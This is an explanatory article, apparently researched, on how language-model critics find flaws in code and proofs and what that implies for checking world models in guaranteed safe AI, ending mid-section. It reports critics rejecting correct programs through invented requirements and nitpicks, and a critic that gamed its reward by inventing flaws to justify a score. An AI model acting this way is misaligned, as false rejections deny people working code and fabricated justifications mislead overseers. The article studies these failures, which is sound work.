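# How well language-model critics find flaws in model outputs, and what that predicts for checking formal world models

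## What is a language-model critic, and how is its success measured?

A language-model critic is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that reads a piece of work and reports what is wrong with it. The work usually comes from another model or from the same model. The critic receives a task and a proposed answer, such as a programming exercise and a program, or a theorem and a proof. It may return a verdict (correct or flawed), a list of flaws in ordinary language, or both. Developers use critics to review code, grade proofs and produce feedback that other models learn from.

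Research on trained critics more or less starts with *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which separates several tasks that people often treat as one. Given a question and an answer, a model can output a yes or no on whether the answer contains any flaw, or it can describe a flaw in words. Given a critique as well, it can judge whether the critique is valid, or write a new answer that addresses it. One example in the paper is a story about a king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary of the story's setting placed it in a medieval kingdom. The verdict on that summary is "flawed", the critique is that it leaves out the video game, and the repair is a new summary that includes it.

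Repair is a different skill from criticism. A model can spot a bug and then write a fix that breaks something else, or improve an answer by rewriting it without identifying the fault. So a study that only checks whether answers get better after self-criticism measures both skills at once. A critic can also list flaws in an answer that it judges to be good. Saunders and colleagues made their critic write a critique of every answer, including perfect ones, and used a separate score to decide whether the answer deserved one, so counting the critiques alone would make every answer look bad.

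### Why it matters for guaranteed safe AI

Critics would be worth measuring for code review alone. The question of whether they could also check a mathematical model of the world comes from a proposal called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems in safety-critical roles carry a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or at least puts a sound upper bound on the probability that it fails.

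A safety proof holds relative to the world model. A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the model, but not that the model describes the world correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate this with a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A proof of safety over those steps then supports a real-world probability of safety of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37% over a thousand steps.

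Engineers can write such models by hand for an aircraft controller. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that fully manual work will be enough for settings that involve human users or a whole economy. One of their suggestions is that language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that describes a process involving chance. On their scale, how much safety the result offers depends partly on how thoroughly someone audits it. They also suggest that AI systems could propose candidate specifications, critique them, and find cases where two candidates conflict. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems. If AI writes both the model and the specification, trust in the guarantee depends on trust in whoever checks them, and at that volume the checker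 will often be another AI.

Software tools can't do this checking alone. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports on 135 game models written by language models, of which 134 passed a mechanical audit but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. Exact match is a strict test, since two models can be written differently and behave the same way, but the average score for structural overlap with the reference was also low, at 0.366 out of 1. Most of these errors were silent, meaning that the model ran but described the wrong game.

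### Four rates and a confusing vocabulary

A critic can be tested on a set of items already known to be flawed or correct. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of flawed items that the critic reports. The miss rate is the share of flawed items that it accepts, so the two add up to 100%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that it rejects. Precision is the share of its reports that are true. None of these measures means much alone, because a critic can get a perfect detection rate by rejecting everything, or avoid false alarms by accepting everything.

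The trouble starts when one reads the literature, because researchers mostly write about "true positives" and "false positives" and disagree about which class is the positive one. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, treat "contains error" as positive, as a doctor would treat a disease. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, treat the valid proof as positive, so their true positive rate is the share of good proofs that a model accepts. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, do the same for programs, and their "false negative" is a correct program that the reviewer rejects. In work on proofs alone, "false positive" can have opposite meanings. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, use it for a model that passes invalid proofs, while Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level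 Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, uses it for pedantic rejection of valid ones. The two conventions translate like this:

| Plain name | When "positive" means flawed | When "positive" means correct |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | True positive rate, recall | True negative rate |
| Miss rate | False negative rate | False positive rate |
| False-alarm rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
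| Precision of the critic's reports | Precision | Negative predictive value |

Precision differs from the other three in that it depends heavily on how many flaws there are to find. Write p for the share of items that are flawed, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. True reports make up p·d of all items and false reports make up (1 − p)·f, which gives

precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

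If a critic with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% checks 100 items, 5 of them flawed, it reports on average 4.5 of the flawed items and 9.5 of the 95 correct ones. Its precision is 4.5 out of 14, or 32%, so about two in three of its reports are wrong. The same critic's precision would be 90% if half the items were flawed, and 8% if one in a hundred were.

When flaws are rare, catching more of them does little to raise precision. If the critic in the example caught all 5 flawed items, its precision would rise only to 34%. Halving the false alarms instead would raise it to 49%. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to measured rates. It calculates that when 10% of programs are buggy, 34.7% of the rejections from a group of current models would be of correct programs. When 30% are buggy, that share drops to 12.1%.

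Some papers instead define precision as the share of accepted answers that are correct, as Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) do in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. In the example, the critic accepts 86 items, of which 85.5 are correct, so its precision is 99.4% by this definition, compared with 32% when computed over the items it flags. The 99.4% is high largely because 95% of the items were correct to begin with. To account for this, Lu and colleagues subtract the starting accuracy from precision and call the difference "verifier gain", which here is 4.4 percentage points.

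A critic's measured success also depends on whether it is scored on whole proofs or single steps. Barkallah and colleagues do both. Suppose a proof has three faulty steps and the critic flags two steps, one rightly and one wrongly. The critic succeeds at the proof level because it rejected a bad proof, but at the step level its detection rate is one in three and its precision is one in two. Barkallah and colleagues also track "coverage", the share of flawed proofs in which the critic finds every fault, and this proof would not count towards it. Coverage seems more relevant for a world model, since a single remaining error may void the guarantee.

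### Where the test flaws come from

Measuring any of these rates requires knowing which flaws an output contains, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, for instance, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe what they had done. However, the flaws people plant may differ from the mistakes models make.

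Natural flaws avoid that problem, but experts have to find them. Kong and colleagues had mathematicians with PhD-level training check 888 model-written proofs from start to finish and separate fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. They kept only proofs on which a verifier model gave inconsistent verdicts over repeated attempts, and dropped those that were trivial to judge. The miss rates therefore describe hard cases, and a critic would presumably do better on an ordinary batch of proofs.

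Matched pairs are a third option. Jin and Chen assembled more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct program and one buggy one. The detection and false-alarm rates then come from the same tasks, so a difference between them can't arise because one set of tasks was harder. But half of the programs are flawed by construction, so precision on matched pairs is a poor guide to precision on a real codebase, as the jump from 32% to 90% in the example shows.

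All of this assumes that the answer key is right. If a share e of the items labelled "correct" in fact contain flaws, each of those that the critic catches counts as a false alarm. The measured false-alarm rate becomes (1 − e)·f + e·d, where f is the true false-alarm rate and d is the detection rate. With f at 5%, d at 90% and e at 10%, the measured rate is 13.5%, nearly three times the true one. With the same labels, a perfect critic would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 10%. Bad labels distort the results of good critics most, so they matter more now that critics are improving. The effect is large in practice. After Farrag checked disputed programs against their written requirements, the false-alarm rate under one prompt fell from 16.0% to 5.9%. The lower figure may be slightly too low, because the search for bad labels concentrated on programs that the critics had rejected. When the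 key instead marks sound work as flawed, detection usually looks worse than it is.

Keys can also be incomplete. One of the test sets from Barkallah and colleagues consists of 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later disclosed. If a critic finds a real error missing from the key, the scoring treats it as a false alarm, so Barkallah and colleagues present their count of false errors on these papers as an upper bound.

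### Right verdict, wrong reason

A critic can reject a flawed proof because of a step that was correct, and a yes-or-no score still counts this as a success. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that most research on AI-assisted oversight has scored only the verdict. They argue that without knowing which error the judge had in mind, we can't be very confident that an oversight method will work on harder problems.

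Kong and colleagues scored eleven models on their verdicts alone, then again with a second model comparing each model's reasoning with the experts' notes. The average detection rate fell by 12.3 percentage points, from about 57% to about 45%, so roughly one correct rejection in five rested on a wrong or incomplete reason. Identifying the right flaw seems much easier in short programs, where there is less code to search. When the reviewers in Farrag's study correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations identified the planted defect 99.5% of the time, according to model judges.

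A model can also recognize that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models judged answers with how well they wrote critiques, and found no clear sign that critiquing was catching up with judging as the models got larger. In checking a world model, the written explanation provides most of the value, because someone then has to fix the model.

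### How developers train critics

The easiest critic to build is a general-purpose model instructed to look for mistakes. Saunders and colleagues built a specialised one by supervised learning, training a model to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. Human reviewers who were given eight machine-written critiques with each summary found about 50% more flaws than unassisted reviewers, in about the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, although the number of serious ones also rose.

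To test whether reviewers were just accepting plausible complaints, the researchers used summaries in which the writers had planted a flaw. On this fairly easy task, reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so detection improved with little loss of precision.

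Most later critics also use reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. No simple program can grade a critique, so one option is to base the rewards on human preferences. People rate or rank several critiques of the same answer, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions become the critic's rewards. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, and McAleese and colleagues used it to build their code critic, CriticGPT. The critic learns to write what the reward model scores highly, so its critiques are limited by how well the raters can tell real flaws from convincing but false ones.

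When experts have already graded the work, a critic can be rewarded for matching their grades. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and rewarded their critic for coming close to the expert's score. They noticed that the critic could get the full reward for a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing flaws to justify it. They therefore trained a second model, a "meta-verifier", to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, and multiplied the critic's reward by that judgement. The average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the meta-verifier produced these quality ratings, and the critic had been trained to satisfy the same kind of judge.

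## Do critics trained for the job catch more bugs in code?

Training helped CriticGPT, OpenAI's 2024 critic, catch more bugs, at least of the kind it trained on. It caught more planted bugs than ChatGPT did when given the same job, and both caught many more than the programmers OpenAI paid to review code. The model is long obsolete, but McAleese and colleagues documented its training closely, and later work has repeated their finding that critics that find more real bugs also tend to invent more.

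### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues trained their critic with human feedback, mostly on code with planted bugs, because people can rate critiques much more easily when they already know where a bug is. They also tried having people rate critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers, but this produced a much worse critic. Many of those answers contain no serious bug, raters can't always tell whether an obscure complaint is right, and two raters comparing the same pair of critiques often disagree about which is better.

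Each contractor who planted bugs in a program also ran an existing critic on it, and OpenAI asked for bugs that this critic missed at least once in three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce the rule, but the planted bugs still became noticeably harder to find.

The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one assembled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a made-up problem. The reward model was trained on the overall rankings, and the critic, a GPT-4 model, was trained to score well with it.

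Contractors from the same pool wrote critiques by hand for comparison with the critic's. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent around 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think these reviewers missed more bugs than the critic mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the Python libraries.

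In one published example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT pointed this out and suggested a safer check, but it also complained that the function opened files only for reading, although the task didn't call for writing to them.

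### Searching for longer critiques

After reinforcement learning, the critic reported fewer problems and a larger share of them were real, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less thorough than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors seldom planted, so training on planted bugs had partly taught it which bugs people tend to plant.

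To get longer critiques without retraining, they added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. Every comment in a critique starts by quoting the code it refers to. The procedure forces the model to begin a quotation, which commits it to finding something to comment on, and samples four continuations. The reward model picks the best two. The procedure then makes the model start another quotation after each of these and samples four more continuations from each, and so on until there have been four rounds. The first round yields 4 critiques and the other three yield 8 each, 28 in total. The winner is the critique with the highest value of

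reward score + λ × number of quoted passages

where λ sets how much an extra comment is worth. At a low λ, a longer critique wins only if the reward model also rates it about as highly as the shorter ones. A higher λ lets in more doubtful comments. The four settings that McAleese and colleagues tried gave between two and five comments per critique on average, and the version they call CriticGPT uses the setting that gives about four.

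As λ rose, the critiques covered more of the real problems but also contained more invented and trivial ones. With the search, the trained critic struck a better balance between the two than ChatGPT could, even when ChatGPT used the same search, but the trade-off remained. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting is best for training other models, because finding out would require separate training data for each setting, which they considered too expensive to collect.

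Adding a person helped more. Contractors who received a CriticGPT critique as a first draft often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and much more thorough than those of unaided contractors. They invented problems at a lower rate than CriticGPT alone, but at a higher rate than unaided contractors. CriticGPT alone had a lower rate than ChatGPT, though McAleese and colleagues describe its rate of invented bugs and nitpicks as "still quite high".

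### What the headline numbers measure

On planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, the most commonly quoted figure is 63%. The paper's abstract reports it as the preference for model critiques over human critiques, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports it as the preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's. Both are correct, since an appendix to the paper lists 62.8% against humans and 62.7% against ChatGPT.

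The fall from over 80% to 63% probably has more than one cause. Contractors had already spotted the natural bugs during ordinary work on ChatGPT, so these were bugs that people can find. The planted bugs were harder for people to find and closer to what the critic had trained on. Another result, in the appendix, is less favorable to teams of humans and critics. Raters preferred contractors with CriticGPT to contractors without it 60.4% of the time, which is no better than CriticGPT's own result against humans.

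Raters also respond to style and length, so their preferences don't measure how many bugs a critic detects. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) similarly describes CriticGPT's results as preferences or comparisons between critiques. But McAleese and colleagues, who developed CriticGPT, also measured how often each critic mentioned a planted bug. Larger models missed fewer bugs whether or not they had trained as critics. By extending that trend, McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without critic training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute (the computing power spent on a model's initial training) to match the trained critic. They call the extrapolation naive, and it applies only to planted bugs.

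There is better evidence that the training also helped with natural bugs. The production version of ChatGPT had received more training than CriticGPT, so the researchers built another version with about as much training as CriticGPT. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than that version.

The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When other raters rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

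The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the difference can't be read as a fourfold improvement in human reviewing. Some of the gap reflects the critic picking out worse answers, and some may reflect critiques swaying the reviewers. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem. Separating these effects would require re-rating the flagged answers without showing the critiques. About three in four of the critic's flags didn't lead to a substantially lower rating.

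In the one experiment that used tests to determine which program was right, critiques made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy. The contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. The critiques covered both solutions and came from an early critic without the search. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power by comparison, because they had sampled many solutions to get these pairs and only one critique for each.

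### Rewarding critiques that lead to working code

Training CriticGPT took months of human ratings. A cheaper way to rate a critique is to have a second model use it to revise the program, then run the tests on the revision. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) call their version CTRL in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a critic from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and used an unchanged copy of the same model to write and revise the programs.

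Training had two stages. In the first, the model wrote critiques using the test results, and the critic learned to imitate those critiques without seeing the results. In the second, the critic wrote several critiques of the same program, and the other model revised the program separately for each one. A critique earned a reward of 1 if its revision passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. After training, the critic works without tests.

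The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming-competition problems, after one round of criticism and revision. The last two columns are percentages of all problems, so the pass rate equals the starting 7.88% plus repairs minus breakages.

| Critic | Pass rate after revision | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, no critic training | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
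| GPT-4o, no critic training | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| CTRL, first stage only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| CTRL, both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The breakage figures look small because few programs were correct to begin with. The untrained critic led to 23% of those correct programs being broken, the half-trained critic to 38%, and the fully trained critic to about 11%. The fully trained critic led to slightly fewer repairs than GPT-4o did, but its overall result was better because it led to fewer correct programs being broken.

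Avoiding changes that break correct code matters more over several rounds of criticism and on easier tasks, where more of the code is correct to begin with. On MBPP+, a set of basic exercises, 77.8% of the programs were correct at the start. Five rounds of criticism from GPT-4o lowered that to 74.6%, while five rounds from the trained critic raised it to 78.7%. On CodeContests, five rounds with the trained critic raised the pass rate to 16.2%.

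The gains didn't carry over everywhere. The trained critic raised GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems, it raised the rate by only about one point, to 33.4%, and GPT-4o did better with the untrained Qwen critic, at 35.4%. The trained critic also tended to recommend larger rewrites, and more of Qwen's programs timed out after revision. On LiveCodeBench, the share that timed out rose from 10.5% before criticism to 16.6% after.

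Xie and colleagues separately tested how well the critic told right programs from wrong ones, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall, averaged over the two classes. The score rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the first stage, when the critic learned from critiques written with the test results in view. Reinforcement learning improved the final programs most, but it raised the critic's score for judging the original ones only to 69.1.

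### Why a correct revision teaches judgement poorly

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in mathematics and worked out its cause. In their set-up, one model (the actor) answers a question, a critic comments, and the actor answers again. They first gave the critic a reward of 1 whenever the second answer was correct, then tried a reward equal to the change in correctness between the two answers. Both rewards made the critic too cautious. The actor spoiled fewer correct answers but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones.

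They then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. The critic became aggressive. The actor fixed more mistakes but didn't get better at leaving correct answers alone. Under each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

All of these rewards depend on what the actor does next, so a critic's mistakes may not lower its reward. A critic that objects to a correct answer still gets the full reward if the actor ignores the objection and gives a correct second answer. The critic also loses no reward for approving a wrong answer that the actor couldn't have fixed anyway.

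Xi and colleagues address this problem by first training the critic to judge answers. In stage one, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the actor's second attempt. Stage two adds a reward for a correct second answer but keeps the verdict reward at a weight of 0.2. It also penalizes the critic for drifting too far from its stage-one version, so that it keeps its ability to judge while it learns to give useful advice.

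With a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the two-stage critic gave the right verdict 85.2% of the time, against 71.4% for a critic trained by the CTRL method. The actor's final accuracy was 58.4% with the two-stage critic, 53.9% with the CTRL one and 45.7% with no critic. In tests with a smaller model, removing the verdict reward and the drift penalty from stage two cut verdict accuracy by 5.1 points but final accuracy by only 1.3, so most of the loss in judgement did not show up in final accuracy.

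These were small models working on questions with known answers, and nobody has to agree that the same recipe is best for code.

More recent work shows that training a model to fix bugs can also make it more likely to edit correct code. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, trained models to debug programs, rewarding them only for passing the tests. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the share of buggy programs it fixed rose from 36.5% to 55.1%. But when they gave it 1,512 correct programs and asked it to fix them, the share it left untouched fell from 30.6% before training to 19.3% after. Models with 9 and 27 billion parameters also became more likely to edit correct code.

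Most of the needless edits left the program still passing its tests, and the 4-billion-parameter model broke slightly fewer correct programs than before training. The request to "fix" a program also encourages changes. But the reward did not discourage needless edits, because every program in training had a bug and the model could never lose reward by altering a correct one. CTRL's critic trained on whatever the other model had written, including programs that already worked, which may be why its training instead reduced damage to working programs.

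Zhan and colleagues added a reward for precise edits. For each known bug, their system takes the reference repair, swaps in the model's own edit for that bug, and reruns the tests. This shows which bugs the model fixed and how many of its edited lines were needed. With this reward, the 4-billion-parameter model fixed as many programs as before (55.3%) and left 48.0% of the correct ones unchanged. It still hadn't trained on any correct programs, so learning to locate bugs precisely seems to have made it less likely to edit code that has none.

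### OpenAI's reviewer in daily use

By 2025 OpenAI had moved from critics for short answers to a reviewer for whole codebases. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer built into Codex, the company's coding agent. The reviewer checks pull requests, proposed code changes that someone normally reviews before they take effect. The team accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many.

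Their rule is to comment only when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost. If P is the probability that a finding is correct, its value is

P × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm)

A comment is worth making when P, the chance that the bug is real, is greater than (V + F)/(S + F), where S is the time saved by catching a real bug, V is the time spent checking the comment and F is the extra time wasted by a false alarm. If checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20, a bug that would take up five hours later is worth reporting when its chance of being real is above about 9%. One that would take up 40 minutes needs a chance above 50%. A typo that would take up five minutes is never worth a comment, even if the reviewer is certain, because checking the comment takes longer than that.

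The right threshold for reporting a bug therefore depends on the job. Trębacz and colleagues distinguish a checker that grades code during a model's training from one that comments on people's work. The training checker can be over-sensitive, since it is meant to catch as many mistakes as possible and often has extra information about the task. The deployed reviewer has to guess what the developer intended, and each wrong guess takes up someone's attention. Instructions can also move the threshold, by telling the critic to report only critical bugs it is certain of or to list everything suspicious.

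Earlier automated reviewers mostly saw only the changed lines and a little code around them. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Improving both is unusual, because adjusting a critic's threshold to catch more issues also raises more false alarms. Training specifically for review helped further. OpenAI had experienced engineers grade review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and comments from the trained model, GPT-5-Codex, were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant than GPT-5's.

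In a talk with the same title as the written report, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Trębacz had also several times dismissed a comment on their own code, only to find after an hour of digging that the reviewer was right. Since even the author of the code can need an hour to see that a comment is correct, people who grade a critic's comments quickly may mark some correct ones as false alarms.

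### What "acted on" does and doesn't show

OpenAI's main evidence from daily use is how often authors change their code after a comment. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud, and 46% of those comments lead to a change. On pull requests written by people, 53% of comments lead to a change. Across OpenAI's own engineering work, 52.7% do.

A code change made in response to a comment suggests that the author, who usually knows the code well, thought the comment was worth acting on, but it doesn't prove there was a bug. Authors often have Codex make the fix, so accepting a doubtful comment can be easier than investigating it. An ignored comment may be correct but trivial, or may raise something the author plans to deal with later. The acted-on rate could therefore be higher or lower than the reviewer's precision. It also doesn't measure missed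 bugs. The reviewer made no comment on 64% of the Codex-written changes, and these figures don't show how many of those were clean.

The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on Codex's code, or that people are less inclined to polish code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both, but their own recall test fits that less well. On issues that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, the reviewer consistently recovered more in human-written code than in Codex-written code. Limiting its reasoning also hurt it more on Codex's code. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's changes, which is a worry, but the test can't settle how serious it is because it excludes any bug the earlier reviewer missed.

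Several developers have since published figures, which look very inconsistent because they treat unanswered comments differently. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, reports that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. This measure counts an unanswered finding in the reviewer's favour, whereas OpenAI's acted-on rate counts it against the reviewer. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) looks only at comments that developers responded to, using 31,073 comments by a commercial reviewer called CodeRabbit. Developers accepted 36.4% of them, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. Developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree, so the rejection rate for all comments could be lower.

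How often a reviewer comments is even harder to interpret, because we can't convert it into a detection rate without knowing how many of the reviewed changes had bugs. In Anthropic's internal use, 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines receive at least one finding, compared with 31% of changes under 50 lines. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that its reviewer gives feedback in 71% of reviews.

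Past failures are a better test because the bugs are known to have mattered. OpenAI describes such a test at Datadog, a monitoring software company, which ran Codex on old pull requests that had passed human review and later caused incidents. Engineers confirmed that Codex's feedback would have made a difference in more than 10 cases, about 22% of the incidents examined. That is useful because human reviewers had missed these bugs, but Codex would not have helped with most of the incidents.

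### How many known bugs reviewers find in 2026

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent measurement of bug detection. They searched the history of 98 open-source projects for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and asked review agents to examine that change without telling them it contained a bug. A panel of three models checked whether any of each agent's first five comments described the bug.

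The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, had found 47.7%. General-purpose models are improving so quickly that the 30-fold compute advantage estimated for CriticGPT's training now matters little. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change was merged, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered afterwards. The second figure is more relevant for a critic meant to find what people overlook.

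Detection fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 tasks from private code at a large company. More of the bugs there could not be recognised from the changed lines alone. Some context isn't in the code at all, such as a promise to keep an old feature working for a particular customer. Writing this context down helps. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, reports that OpenAI's reviewer found 98% of planted rule violations when it had the project's rules and 58.3% without them. This was OpenAI's own test, and it measured whether the reviewer could apply rules that someone had already written.

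The agents could also have used their tools more. Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps and spent most of the rest reading and searching. Yang and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging more exploration raised detection by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. Using several agents together raised detection by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

Other benchmarks give much lower numbers. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which presents a competing review tool, reports 5% recall and 28% precision for Codex. Claude Opus 4.6, which found nearly half the bugs in the test by Yang and colleagues, is among the systems with 23–29% recall and 7–8% precision. This benchmark counts any comment that doesn't match a listed issue as a false alarm, and Opus 4.6 made a dozen or more comments for each one that matched. Yang and colleagues count a review as a success if any of its first five comments describes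 the known bug, even if the other four are false alarms.

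## How often do critics report bugs that are not there?

In an influential test, critics that had to explain and fix what they rejected turned down about 61% of correct programs on average. In a November 2026 replication, newer models given the same prompt rejected about 6%. The change in models probably explains most of the difference, but some of it arose because many of the programs counted as correct had bugs. Critics still differ widely in how often they reject correct work. In another test from the same month, some models rejected more than half of the correct hardware designs they saw.

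### Rejecting programs that work

Jin and Chen gave five models a written requirement and a short Python program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. The models couldn't run any code. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no, and a longer one also asked for a brief explanation. The longest asked for a yes or no and then, if the answer was no, for an explanation and a corrected program.

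Every model rejected more correct programs on every benchmark when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short exercises, the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected rose from 26% to 73%. On MBPP's basic exercises, it rose from 36% to 88%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share rose less, from 26% to 36% on HumanEval. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rejected 75% of the correct MBPP programs even when it gave only a verdict.

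The stricter verdicts did catch a few more bugs. GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval programs under the shortest prompt and none under the longest. CriticGPT's developers found a similar trade-off when they made its critiques longer. Asking for an explanation alone had less consistent effects. On HumanEval, it made Mistral Small, another open model, more lenient, and its false alarms fell from 36% to 31% while its misses rose from 7% to 15%.

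Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of these false rejections by the main reason the model gave. In 48%, the model claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. In another 14% it relied on a requirement nobody had stated, in 13% on a supposed mistake at a boundary (such as stopping one item too early), and in 12% on a misreading of the requirement. The remaining categories include extreme edge cases, imagined crashes, and complaints about speed or style.

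A critic can wrongly object to a program that correctly returns the largest number in a list. It might add a requirement, such as also returning the number's position. It might rely on an extreme edge case, such as a list of a trillion numbers, or imagine a runtime error that the code can't produce. It might also nitpick the variable names. Complaints about style and speed were rare in practice, so telling a critic to ignore style wouldn't remove many false alarms.

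Sometimes a model's explanation contradicted its verdict. In these cases, GPT-4o had nearly always rejected a program that its explanation described as fine, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had usually approved a program and then described defects in it.

With the longest prompt, the critic writes a corrected program, which Jin and Chen used to test its objection. They ran the original and the correction on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generated. They overturned the rejection if both programs passed and behaved identically, or if the correction failed where the original passed. This cut the average false-alarm rate from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, but let through slightly more buggy programs for most models.

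### From 61% to 6%

Jin and Chen acknowledge that their rates depend on the benchmark's reference programs being correct. Farrag checked that assumption and repeated the study with six newer models from six companies, most of them small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table shows the average share of "correct" programs that the models rejected.

| Comparison | Verdict only | Explain and fix | What changed from the row above |
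|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 41.9% | 60.7% | – |
| Newer models, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% | Models, sampling settings, system prompt |
| Audited programs | 10.6% | 16.0% | Unconfirmed labels and duplicates removed, Java programs added, new averaging and stricter reading of verdicts |
| Disputed labels settled | 3.7% | 5.9% | Defective "correct" programs removed, some wrongly excluded ones restored |

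Better models are the most likely cause of the fall from 60.7% to 20.3%, but the settings and the way Farrag accessed the models also changed, and the study can't separate these effects. Better labels can't be the cause, because the programs and the scoring were the same.

The audit began with the benchmark's own tests. Each MBPP test defines a function containing three assertions, such as "for this input, the program must return 4". The released code never called that function, so any program that loaded passed, including all 533 entries labelled correct and 252 labelled buggy. When Farrag ran the assertions, 507 of the entries labelled correct passed and none of those labelled buggy did.

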